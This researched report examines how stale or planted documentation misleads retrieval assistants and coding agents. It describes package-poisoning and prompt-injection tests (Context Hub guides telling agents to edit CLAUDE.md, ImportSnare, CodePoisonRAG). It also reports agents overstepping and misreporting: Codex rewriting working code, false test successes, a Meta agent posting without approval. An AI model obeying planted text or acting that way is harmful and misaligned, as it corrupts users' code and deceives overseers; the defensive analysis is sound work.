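With the clean wiki, the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.03. With the contaminated wiki, it is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.32, but the assistant's stated confidence is the same.

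Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, found a similar pattern in two small models. They gave each model a passage with the right answer, either alone or with two false passages. The false passages raised calibration error by 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 35.1% for a DeepSeek model of the same size, while average stated confidence stayed about the same. Adding irrelevant passages raised average stated confidence.

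All four models tested were poorly calibrated when given ordinary search results from Wikipedia, with average calibration errors between 0.41 and 0.58. Stated confidence was also a weak guide to which answers were wrong. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in only 55–68% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. A company that showed only high-confidence answers from such a model would still show many wrong ones. These models have seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

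*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) is more encouraging. Calibration worsened when none of ten passages supported the right answer, but became very good when one did. Adding ten more unhelpful passages made little difference. These results may differ from *NOVA*'s because an unhelpful passage doesn't necessarily offer a competing answer. Larkfield's shutdown procedure would fall into the first case, since no passage would support the right answer.

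A model's wording may sound certain even when its internal probabilities show doubt. In *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026), models judged claims using evidence from PubMed (a medical database), Google and Wikipedia. The probabilities they assigned to their verdicts were highest when all three sources agreed, and lowest and most scattered when none did. The paper proposes reporting these probabilities for each source. However, pages on a wiki would also agree if they had copied the same error.

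Liu and colleagues instead trained models on about 2,000 examples to judge the passages before stating a confidence, which improved calibration by 8–11%. One of their rules is that when passages contradict one another, the model should give the answer and confidence it would have given without them. For a private address, that confidence should be very low, which is a useful signal to the developer. The rule doesn't help when no other passage contradicts the wrong one.

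### One wrong claim among many

A long answer can be almost entirely right and still do damage. If a guide to the payments service makes 20 claims and only the address is wrong, the guide is 95% accurate. A developer who checks five claims at random has a 25% chance of checking the address. Otherwise, all five checks succeed and the developer trusts the guide more.

*MIRAGE*, whose types of altered passages include misleading omissions, also proposes a defence for long answers. It works between the search and the final answer:

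1. Software splits the retrieved passages into sentences and treats each as a claim.
2. A small language model compares claims from different passages and estimates whether one supports or contradicts the other. The system also searches for evidence against the highest-ranked claims.
3. The software scores each claim, mainly by how many others support it, and removes claims that conflict with the rest.
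4. A gate checks whether the remaining claims contain few contradictions and come from several websites.
5. If they pass, the main model writes an answer from those claims only. If they fail, it receives no passages and answers from its own knowledge.

The test used four sets of questions that call for long answers, with 20 passages per question. GPT-4o-mini made slight changes to passages to introduce errors while keeping the text fluent and on topic. A separate program split each answer into claims, checked them against evidence and gave a score out of 100.

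| Model | No passages | Clean passages, ordinary RAG | Half altered, ordinary RAG → MIRAGE | All altered, ordinary RAG → MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 70.3 | 82.7 | 54.4 → 80.5 | 37.7 → 73.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 85.3 | 53.9 → 83.4 | 39.9 → 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 70.6 | 41.7 → 71.9 | 25.1 → 70.3 |

When half the passages were altered, MIRAGE recovered nearly all the accuracy that ordinary RAG had lost. When all were altered, it scored only slightly higher than the models did without passages. In a separate check, the gate let through 87.2% of the questions with clean passages, 48.6% of those with a mixture, and none of those with only altered passages, so the models were answering that last group from memory.

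A company wiki is a much harder case. Larkfield's pages all come from one website, so every question would fail the gate, and the model has no memory of the payment address to fall back on. Larkfield could instead count the wiki, the inventory system and the settings of its running programs as separate sources.

Copied errors would still cause trouble. In MIRAGE's score for a claim, the largest term is log(1 + n), where n is the number of claims that support it. If three pages contain the same wrong address, each has two supporters and gets log 3, or about 1.1 points. A single correct page has no supporters and gets log 1, which is zero. The test contained few repeated errors, because GPT-4o-mini altered passages one at a time, and separate errors are more likely to contradict one another. *MIRAGE* acknowledges that misinformation repeated across sources may appear trustworthy.

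### How readers respond to citations

The developer could open the link after step 2, scroll up and find the heading "Test system", but experiments suggest that most people wouldn't. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated its answers. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were taken at random from other people's questions, though less than when the links were relevant. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They checked the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, even though hovering over a citation to see its address counted as a check.

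In a larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults search answers on subjects such as gun control and inflation. Reference links raised trust equally whether they were valid or were invented and broken. The links also led people to click more and spend longer on the results, so they did encourage some checking.

People still seem to check few references when they use newer assistants. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants that were current in mid-2025. For every assistant, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. A study of 12 students is weak evidence by itself, but the results fit those of the larger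 studies.

Citations can help when they lead to correct information. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions, each with an AI answer. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, clickable sources or both. The table shows how often people submitted the AI's answer as their own.

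| Shown with the answer | AI answer right | AI answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In one experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. This is the closest evidence for the effect of a fluent, well-organised answer, though the experiment didn't test numbered steps. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers, and company assistants usually give both sources and explanations.

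Links to sources help readers catch an AI's errors only when the linked pages are accurate, as most were in this experiment. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants who clicked a source got 37.0% of questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. In the contaminated wiki, the link for "version 12" would only confirm the error. Of the experiment's 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source.

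### Showing doubt to the reader

Adding a confidence label may not solve the problem, because readers interpret such labels in different ways. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while one thought it measured how closely the answer followed its source. By that measure, "version 12" would score 100%. Another assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source labels had a small effect on first impressions, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

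Labels can also lower trust indiscriminately. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting uncertain text in colour reduced trust in the whole answer, even when other colours marked high-confidence text. A warning on every answer might therefore make Larkfield's engineers distrust the correct ones too.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that expresses doubt in words instead. The method adjusts a model's confidence using questions with known answers, then rewrites each answer with hedging phrases of matching strength. This improved calibration for all three confidence measures tested. Larkfield would have to take the known answers from its running systems, because using answers from the wiki would calibrate the model to express confidence about version 12.

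Three other remedies give the reader something specific to check. Their likely effect differs between Larkfield's errors:

| Error | Show the page's date | Quote the source line | State conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database version 12 | Helps, because the page is visibly old | Confirms the error | Helps if another page gives 16 |
| Test address for payments | Little help if somebody edited the page recently | Helps if the quotation includes the heading | Helps if the search also finds pay-live |
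| Swapped shutdown steps | Makes the altered page look up to date | Confirms the error | No help, because no page has the right order |

None of these reader experiments tested page dates, so the case for showing them rests on reasoning. A date is very easy to display and might have prompted the engineer to check the database version. The date when somebody last compared the value with the running system would be more useful than the date of the last edit.

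Quoting the source line has better support, and it spares readers a click that most never make. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested citations that unfold into source excerpts within the answer. In a lab study, people who used them wrote substantially better corrections of AI-generated claims than people who used a chatbot to question the papers, with about the same effort. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) studied a data-analysis chatbot whose citations opened a window showing the steps and results behind each claim. Readers rated incorrect claims as less accurate with these citations than with program code or no explanation. The evidence in that study could expose the error, but for the payment address only the heading can, so an assistant should quote "Test system: host pay-test, port 8443" instead of the line alone.

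The best evidence for stating conflicts openly is indirect. Some wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment came with self-contradictory explanations. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures came to about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of 12 explanations contained contradictions, and these arose by chance, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

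An explicit statement that two pages disagree should be easier to notice than a mismatch between figures. It needs to include each page's heading and date, or the developer will have to guess between pay-test and pay-live. The developer also has to see it before anyone uses the value, but a coding assistant may mention the conflict and still put pay-test into the program.

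## Version numbers, packages and endpoints in software work

A coding agent reads and edits a project's files and runs commands. When it takes a wrong value from a wiki, it writes the value into a program and often runs that program a minute later. Running the program exposes some errors immediately but never exposes others, so it helps to sort configuration errors by how they appear.

### Errors that fail at once, later or never

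Suppose Larkfield asks an agent to build the new checkout program, and the agent takes five wrong statements from the wiki. One is about a package, a bundle of ready-made code that a program downloads and uses.

| Wrong statement | What the program does | When somebody finds out |
|---|---|---|
| The old name of a package that Larkfield has renamed | Fails to install, because no package has that name | At once |
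| A driver for database version 12 | Connects to version 16, then fails on a type of data that version 12 didn't have | When the first such record arrives |
| A function that its makers plan to remove | Works, but prints a warning | At the upgrade that removes the function |
| Host pay-test for customers' payments | Sends payments to the test system, which accepts them without moving any money | When somebody compares the orders with the bank statement |
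| Prices as floating-point numbers | Records some amounts one cent too low | Perhaps at the annual audit |

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which can't represent most decimal prices exactly. The stored value for $19.99 is slightly less than 19.99. Multiplying it by 100 to get cents gives 1998.9999999999998, and a program that then drops the fraction records 1,998 cents. The same program correctly records $20.00 as 2,000 cents. If Larkfield sells an item 10,000 times at $19.99, its accounts will be $100 short. Programmers avoid this by storing prices as whole cents.

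The same line of code can be safe or unsafe depending on which version of a package is installed. Bai, Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *APILOT*, collected functions from 15 popular Python packages that had become outdated for security reasons. Some still worked but were due for removal after a warning period of more than 100 days. Others had a security hole that a later release fixed without changing the function's name. Outdated documents can also bring retired versions into AI answers. A single outdated document overturned 17–35% of correct software answers when Ahmed and colleagues told models to follow it.

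### What an agent notices when it runs the code

An agent that tries to install the renamed package usually notices the problem, because its own command returns an error. It then has to find the right name, and some agents guess. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, removed every value that a task required and recorded whether the agent reported that it was stuck. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the Opus model reported this in all eight trials, Sonnet in two and Haiku in one. GPT-5 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, never did in eight trials and made a confident, wrong change each time. At Larkfield, most of these agents would probably try a few plausible package names until one installed.

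Running the checkout program won't reveal that the driver is old if the test data contains nothing new. The function due for removal prints a warning, but the agent may ignore it because the program still works. The wrong payment address is a worse problem because the test system confirms the payment. That makes the agent, and anyone reading its report, more confident that the address is right.

An attempt to install a missing package stops failing once somebody registers the package's name. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes a scan of 6,214 domains of large technology firms, defence contractors and other big companies. Many of these sites publish guides for AI systems in files called llms.txt. Of 8,265 such files, 120 pointed to at least one package or domain name that nobody had registered. The researchers registered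 a handful of the names and uploaded packages that only contacted the researchers' server. Within an hour, a computer at a Fortune 500 company had installed one, and a few dozen installations followed. According to the records, several coding agents were involved, including Claude and Codex.

A false statement can enter a document store without an attacker writing it. The security company Aikido traced one nonexistent package, react-codeshift, to a set of AI-written instructions for coding agents. A model had apparently merged the names of two real packages. Other programmers copied the instructions, and the name spread to 237 projects. After one of Aikido's researchers registered the name, the package kept getting a couple of downloads a day, which the company attributes to agents following the instructions.

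### Instruction files that contradict the code

Many projects contain an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that records the team's conventions and how to build the project. A coding agent reads this file at the start of every session, so the retrieval factor in the chain is 1.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, give an example from Supabase, an open-source database platform. Its developers moved their dashboard from version 18 to version 19 of React, a library for building user interfaces. For 13 days afterwards, a file for coding agents still listed React 18 and included an instruction to skip version 19 patterns.

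Xu and Wu also report that companies never revised 73.8% of their AI configuration files. The figure comes from *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which examined 441 private projects from 27 companies over about 14 months. Only 217 of the projects had such files. The figure doesn't show how many files were wrong, because a correct file needs no revision and a new one has had little time to become outdated.

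When a written standard contradicts the existing code, agents follow the standard. Mohammadi and colleagues tested such conflicts, for example over whether to store money as whole cents, and in all 39 trials the agents followed the standard on every contested decision. When the standard demanded the worse practice and the code used the better one, the agents still followed the standard and divided money into floating-point numbers. In a further comparison, agents wrote the better form in 100% of decisions with a correct standard, 33% with no standard and 0% with an outdated one.

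Xu and Wu tested a one-sentence remedy, an instruction to follow the existing code wherever documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in the final reply. They built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code used one convention throughout and the instruction file asked for another. The projects covered 16 kinds of convention, each in both directions, so that a model's own preference could not decide the result. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project. In half of the 320 runs, the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects, included the extra sentence.

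| | Claude Code, without → with the sentence | Codex CLI, without → with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the existing code | 7.5% → 94.4% | 0.8% → 88.3% |
| Replies that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 → 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 → 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 → 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 → 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 → 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 → 80 of 80 |

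Overall, the sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Without it, Claude Code nearly always pointed out that the code and the file disagreed, but still usually followed the file. Money and configuration were the only conventions for which it followed the file less than half the time, and they are among those where a mistake does the most harm. In 20 runs, Codex CLI went further and changed working code to match the outdated file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them.

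Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to the way agents receive the two sources. The instruction file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that hidden text in a web page can't take control of them. The result fits this explanation, but the experiment didn't vary how the code reached the model, so other causes remain possible.

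The experiment could not show one weakness of the sentence, because the instruction file was the outdated source in every project. Suppose Larkfield decides to switch from floating-point prices to whole cents and records the new rule before anyone changes the code. An agent with the extra sentence would keep writing floating-point prices. It should at least report the conflict, so the sentence is still worth adding if somebody reads the reports. A team changing a convention could state in the file that the new rule overrides the existing code.

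### Stale commands and paths

An outdated convention affects the finished code, while an outdated command mostly affects the work leading up to it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated lines from active open-source projects: a command for running tests, the name of the file that held a piece of code, and a description of how to add a component. Each line included a path that had been correct until the developers moved the code.

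In 732 runs across 22 tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were asked to fix bugs in these projects with the line left stale, corrected or removed.

| | Stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command: runs that used the old path | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure: runs that used the old path | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location: runs that used the old path | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
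| Test command: Sonnet's average number of tool calls | 7.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |

A tool call is one action, such as reading a file or running a command. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whatever the line contained. Sonnet made about two more calls per run with the stale test command than with the corrected one, an increase of a third, but this difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference. The row for the outdated code location contains zeros because none of the tasks needed the file it named.

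The test command should have failed because its folder no longer existed. But the agents shortened its output by piping it through a second command that displays only part of it. A shell normally reports whether the last command in such a chain worked, and the second command did, so the system recorded a success although no tests had run. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale line, the first check of the bug fix was a false success of this kind. Sonnet went on to run real tests, but a less thorough agent could have stopped after the first check.

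Agents rarely reported the stale line. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 eventually reached the current one, but only 21 final reports mentioned the problem. None suggested correcting the instruction file, and no agent edited it in any of the 732 runs. The prompt had asked only for a bug fix, so leaving the file alone was defensible, but the next agent will run into the same line.

Deleting a wrong line is therefore a reasonable choice for a convention but a poor one for a command. Mohammadi and colleagues found that having no standard was better than having an outdated one, because the code can show the convention. Without the test command, however, Sonnet needed as many calls as with the outdated one, and agents often guessed the old folder for the procedure. Deleting the whole file is also a poor choice. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that after projects adopted coding agents,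 code complexity rose by 53% in those without AI configuration files and by 27% in those with them. This difference may arise because careful teams are more likely to write such files.

Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest four safeguards, none of them tested:

- The agent software checks the instruction file for paths that don't exist.
- The shell reports a failure if any command in a chain fails.
- The agent treats "no tests ran" as a failed test.
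- An agent that works around a missing path mentions it in the final report and proposes a correction.

The path check is the easiest to add because a program can detect a missing folder without deciding whether the file or the code is right.

### Planted packages in shared documentation

Context Hub is an open-source service that gives coding agents guides to other companies' software. Anyone can submit a guide, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. Ng, the AI researcher who launched the service, plans to let agents share what they learn about tools and any documentation errors they find.

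In March 2026, Mickey Shmueli tested what would happen if the maintainers accepted a guide that named a nonexistent package, and he reported the results in *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* on the LAP Blog. He discloses that he develops LAP, a competing open-source service, so he could benefit from an alarming result. But he published the counts for every setting, and a script searched the files for the exact package name, so scoring the results took little judgment.

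He altered two guides, one for Stripe Checkout, which takes card payments, and one for Plaid Link, which connects bank accounts. Each presented the invented package as a normal part of the setup. He served them from a local copy, so nothing false reached the public service. Claude Code then set up each product ten times with every combination of three models and four effort settings, for 240 runs. The write-up gives no version numbers for the models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), so the results can't be matched to particular releases.

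| | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid: put the package into the project | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Plaid: added it to CLAUDE.md | 35 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Plaid: warned the user | 0 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Stripe: put the package into the project | 40 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Stripe: added it to CLAUDE.md | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Stripe: warned the user | 0 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

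Haiku added the package every time and never mentioned a problem. Sonnet warned in almost half of its runs but added the package anyway in some of them. On the Stripe task, Opus kept the package out of the code in all 40 runs but warned the user in only nine. A company therefore can't rely on the absence of a warning or assume that a warning means the agent left the package out.

These rates probably overstate the danger of an ordinary wrong page. The system prompt instructed the agent to always consult the service and follow the setup steps in the documentation. The guides also directed the agent to add the package to CLAUDE.md as a project rule, which is prompt injection rather than a planted statement like the package name in the setup steps.

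The 15 Opus runs that changed CLAUDE.md are the most worrying result for the strongest model. The change appeared in one of ten runs at the lowest effort setting and in four to six of ten at the others, so more effort didn't prevent it. A programmer who saves the file to the shared project passes the false rule on to colleagues and their agents. Shmueli calls this spread proven, but he reset the folder before each run and never tested a later session. Xu and Wu's results make it likely that a later agent would follow the rule.

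According to LAP Blog, someone filed a detailed vulnerability report with Context Hub on March 12, and the maintainers assigned it to a team member but never replied in public. Three proposed security fixes were also awaiting review, while new guides were often approved within hours. Because of this, Shmueli did not submit his own findings to the project. He reports no fix by the end of his audit on March 23, and anyone who wants to use the service would need to check what has changed since. The makers of Context7, a similar service, had published a fix for a related weakness in February.

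Two studies attacked systems that retrieve documentation or code examples before writing a program. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) planted references to attacker-controlled packages in documentation for Python, Rust and JavaScript. Success rates exceeded 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib, and the attack could still succeed when planted text made up only 0.01% of the collection. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) planted 85 code examples in Java and C, each with a chosen security weakness. Every example ranked in the top three search results for the matching request, and 80–93% of the generated programs contained the weakness, depending on the model. Adding security advice to the prompt reduced this to 40–71%.

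Both studies used text designed to be found or copied, so their rates don't apply to ordinary outdated pages. The code in *CodePoisonRAG* still does what the user asked for, so running it doesn't show that anything is wrong.

### Checking values outside the documentation

Larkfield can't check the wiki against itself, so it needs a second source for each kind of value. A package registry is the catalogue from which installers download packages. A lock file lists the exact version of every package in a build that worked. The table shows what each remedy could do about four of the errors in the checkout program. Its entries are based on reasoning, because no single experiment has compared these remedies.

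| Remedy | Renamed package | Driver for version 12 | Test address for payments | Floating-point prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the package registry | Catches it, unless a stranger has registered the name | Can show that a newer driver exists | No help | No help |
| Compare with the lock file | Flags a name that isn't listed | Flags it if the list has the right driver | No help | No help |
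| Ask the live service | No help | Catches it, because the database reports version 16 | Catches it if the service identifies itself as a test system | No help |
| Use documentation for the installed version | Helps if it has the new name | Prevents it | No help | No help |
| Run tests | Catches it | Catches it if the tests use version 16 and its new data types | Catches it only if a test checks where the money went | Catches it only with amounts like $19.99 |
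| Have a person approve the change | Catches it if the approver looks up the name | Depends on the approver | Catches it if approval covers addresses | Depends on the approver |

A registry lookup takes seconds, and some agents already do something similar. The security company TrendAI describes how Claude Code searches the web and reads documentation to verify that a package exists. According to tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists — and It's Malicious* (2026), agents that run installations and read the errors invent about half as many package names as models without tools. Live registry checks do better still but miss some cases. These figures are second-hand and concern names that models invent, not names they read in a document.

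The lookup's main weakness is that it only establishes that a package exists. In *ImportSnare*, the attacker can upload the package before or after planting the text, so a lookup would find it. Larkfield could instead keep its own registry of approved packages and block agents from installing anything else. Installing a package with an unknown name would then fail at once, even if a stranger had registered that name. A lock file gives similar protection as long as the agent can't add entries to it.

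For version numbers and addresses, the running system is the best source. A harmless query returns the orders database's version, which takes less time than finding the wiki page and can't be out of date. For the payment address, the service's reply has to include the system's name, because a connection test would succeed on both pay-test and pay-live. Agents should run these checks with read-only accounts so that a check on the live payments service can't charge a customer.

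Version-pinned documentation gives the agent only the manual for the release that a project uses, as VersionRAG does by filtering its search. Pinning works well for software from outside companies, which usually publish a manual for each release. It does not help with internal addresses or with false statements in the right manual. The directory page *Context Hub* lists versioned documentation among the service's features, but a version number would not have helped with Shmueli's altered guides.

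Bai and colleagues tested the opposite approach, a list of what not to use. Their program collected outdated functions from the packages' development history, searched for them in model-written code, and had the model rewrite the code without them. Across seven models from 2024 or earlier, this reduced recommendations of functions due for removal from 28.8% to 5.7%, of functions with a repaired security hole from 25.4% to 2.1%, and of functions whose usage had changed from 53.4% to 5.7%. The models had drawn the outdated functions from their training data, but the check depends only on the finished code, so it should also work when the source is a wrong page, provided somebody keeps the list current.

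Tests can catch errors that no lookup would, but only if they come from an independent source. If the agent reads pay-test on the wiki and writes both the program and its test, the test will check for pay-test and pass. Xu and Wu restored each project's original tests before scoring a run, and a company can get similar protection by preventing agents from editing existing tests. For code that calculates money, a person who knows the accounts should supply a few amounts and the correct totals.

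Human approval is the slowest of these remedies, and companies often skip it. The Next Web reports that agents frequently install packages without anyone checking, and cites the head of the security company Socket, who sees virtually no human involvement in some cases. Approval is practical if it covers only new packages, changed addresses and edits to instruction files. In Shmueli's Stripe runs, a reviewer who looked only at new packages would have approved all 15 projects in which Opus had changed CLAUDE.md.

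Larkfield can also change its systems so that damaging errors cause an immediate failure. If the network blocks live programs from reaching test hosts, a checkout program that uses the address pay-test can't take any orders. If the payments service rejects any amount that isn't a whole number of cents, a floating-point price causes an error on the first sale that produces a fraction of a cent. An agent that runs the program in the same conditions will then get an error message it can act on. The network team should take the list of test and live hosts from the inventory system, because a list copied from the wiki could include pay-test as a live host.

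## Operational guidance and emergency procedures

Engineers can test a program before customers use it, but an operator following a runbook usually works on the live system, often in a hurry, so a wrong step can do damage before anyone checks it.

### The Amazon and Meta incidents

Amazon's retail website broke down several times in early March 2026, and accounts of AI's role differ. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune article, relays a Financial Times report that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. A document prepared for an internal meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents that began months earlier. Somebody deleted that phrase before the meeting, according to the newspaper, which had seen both versions. CNBC reported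 that the executive in charge planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code or AWS, its cloud business. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still considers the cause unrelated to AI, because its systems let one team's mistake have a wider effect than it should have. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* also reported, citing the Financial Times, that Amazon had introduced a new approval rule for engineers who work with AI, which Amazon denies.

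Fortune blamed the wiki advice for the website's crash in its headline, but Amazon's statement doesn't specify which incident involved the wiki. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon attributed the six-hour outage to a faulty code deployment, so the outage isn't evidence of what an outdated page can do. The two accounts may also be more compatible than they look, because the deleted phrase was about a pattern over several months, while Amazon's denials are about the outages of a single week. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Amazon's statement includes neither the wiki page nor the advice.

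According to Amazon's explanation, an engineer acted on wrong advice and the system let the mistake spread. Preventing either failure would have reduced the harm.

An incident at Meta in the same month shows how readily people act on an agent's advice. According to Futurism, citing reports by The Information and The Verge, an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity level.

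Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only answered a question. A footer identified the author as a bot, and an employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this, but an engineer still acted on the advice. In Meta's view, the engineer could have avoided the incident by making other checks. The reports mention no contaminated document, and Futurism partly attributes the error to hallucination. The case is therefore evidence only about the last factor in the chain, the chance that somebody acts on a wrong answer.

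### How a procedure can be wrong

A version number is right or wrong by itself, but a correct step in a procedure can do damage because of what comes before or after it. Procedures have several features that single facts lack:

- The order matters. Larkfield's altered runbook contains the right three steps, but it cuts the power before saving the waiting orders.
- Some steps have preconditions. Cutting the power is safe only if no orders are waiting.
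- Many steps depend on a threshold, such as a temperature, a dose or a waiting time. Among the critical failures that *How2Everything* (2026) lists for AI-written instructions is a recipe that soaks lentils for 30 minutes instead of 8 hours.
- Emergency procedures name people to call, and those people change jobs.
- Some steps are irreversible. An engineer can restart a program, but can't recover an order that nobody saved.

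*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of sequence error in a simulated cockpit. In the first, a step has no effect until the pilot has completed an earlier one. For example, the engine won't restart until the fuel pump has been on, and the pilot notices that nothing happened. In the second, the step works out of sequence but breaks a safety rule, and the simulator gives no warning. Larkfield's swapped steps are of this second, more dangerous kind, because the storage powers off whether or not the orders are safe.

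Length adds to the risk. Suppose a runbook has 12 steps, and each has a 2% chance of containing an error, independently of the others. Then

P(at least one error) = 1 − 0.98¹² = 1 − 0.785 = 0.215.

If an audit found that 98% of all steps were correct, 21.5% of the runbooks would still contain at least one wrong step. For 95% of the runbooks to be entirely correct, the error rate per step would have to fall to about 0.43%.

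Real errors are probably not independent, because a neglected runbook tends to have several. Clustering means that fewer runbooks contain errors, but each faulty one contains more. With the same 2% average, the share of runbooks with an error could range from 2%, if every step in the faulty ones was wrong, to 24%, if no runbook had more than one wrong step. The 21.5% figure is near the top of that range.

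### A procedure that no runbook contains

A model can also produce a dangerous procedure from two runbooks that were each correct when written. Larkfield has two servers, North and South. In 2022 the orders database ran on South, and North held the backups. Larkfield has since swapped their roles. Each period has its own runbook for repairing a damaged installation.

The indexing software has split the 2022 and 2025 runbooks into two chunks each, after step 2. When an engineer asks how to repair the database, the search returns the first chunk of the 2022 version and the second chunk of the 2025 version. Neither chunk includes a date, and the model joins them into one answer.

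| Step | 2022 runbook | 2025 runbook | Assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop new orders | Stop new orders | Stop new orders |
| 2 | Copy the database to North | Copy the database to South | Copy the database to North |
| 3 | Erase South | Erase North | Erase North |
| 4 | Reinstall on South | Reinstall on North | Reinstall on North |

An engineer who followed the answer would copy the database onto the server where it already runs and then erase that server, destroying both the original and the copy. Following the outdated 2022 runbook from start to finish would lose some old backups but keep the database, so in this case the mixed answer does more harm than the outdated runbook.

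All four lines of the answer come from the retrieved passages, so a check that compares each line with those passages would accept them. A search for contradictions might also find nothing wrong, because the two chunks describe different steps. Some models might detect that the procedure erases the server it has just copied to, but Larkfield can't rely on that. Three of the four steps differ between the versions, so the steps can combine in eight ways, and six of these match neither runbook.

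Some newer systems retrieve whole procedures. *SiriusHelper* (2026), an assistant for operators of data platforms, stores each approved procedure as a single record. The search compares the user's question with the record's description of the problem and returns the entire record, including every step and its origin. *SOPRAG* (2026) selects one industrial procedure, converts its steps into a fixed sequence and restricts the model to that sequence. Both designs should prevent the mixture above if the search picks the right version. Neither would correct a wrong step, because the model has to reproduce it.

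*SiriusHelper* also lists, for each step, what the operator should see before going on. If Larkfield's shutdown runbook required the display to show zero waiting orders before anyone cut the power, an operator following the swapped steps would have a reason to stop. A saboteur could delete that requirement too, but would have to know that it mattered.

### Models with right, wrong and missing instructions

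Models carry out emergency procedures unreliably when they are given no documents. Yuan and colleagues gave 12 models 73 tasks, such as restarting an engine in flight, based on the handbooks of two light aircraft. The models could read instruments and operate controls but received no procedure text. A run succeeded only if the model reached every required state and broke none of the task's safety rules. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4% of tasks.

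Two thirds of the failed runs achieved the main result, such as a running engine, but missed other required settings. Models also skipped steps they had carried out in another run of the same task. In failed runs, several models gave similar reasons for their actions, which were plausible as general aviation knowledge but conflicted with the handbook for that aircraft. A model that relies on general practice will make the same kind of mistake with a company's systems, which is a strong argument for giving it the right document.

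Islam, Sarker and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs with Context-Specific Knowledge for Mitigating Misinformation in SMEs*, asked a small Qwen model which number Australian businesses should call to report an urgent cyber incident. The model gave a wrong number from memory, but gave the official hotline when it could retrieve from a collection of 31 documents. The researchers chose this single question as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often retrieval corrects such errors. Retrieval worked here because the collection contained the current number, and an outdated leaflet could just as easily have supplied an old one.

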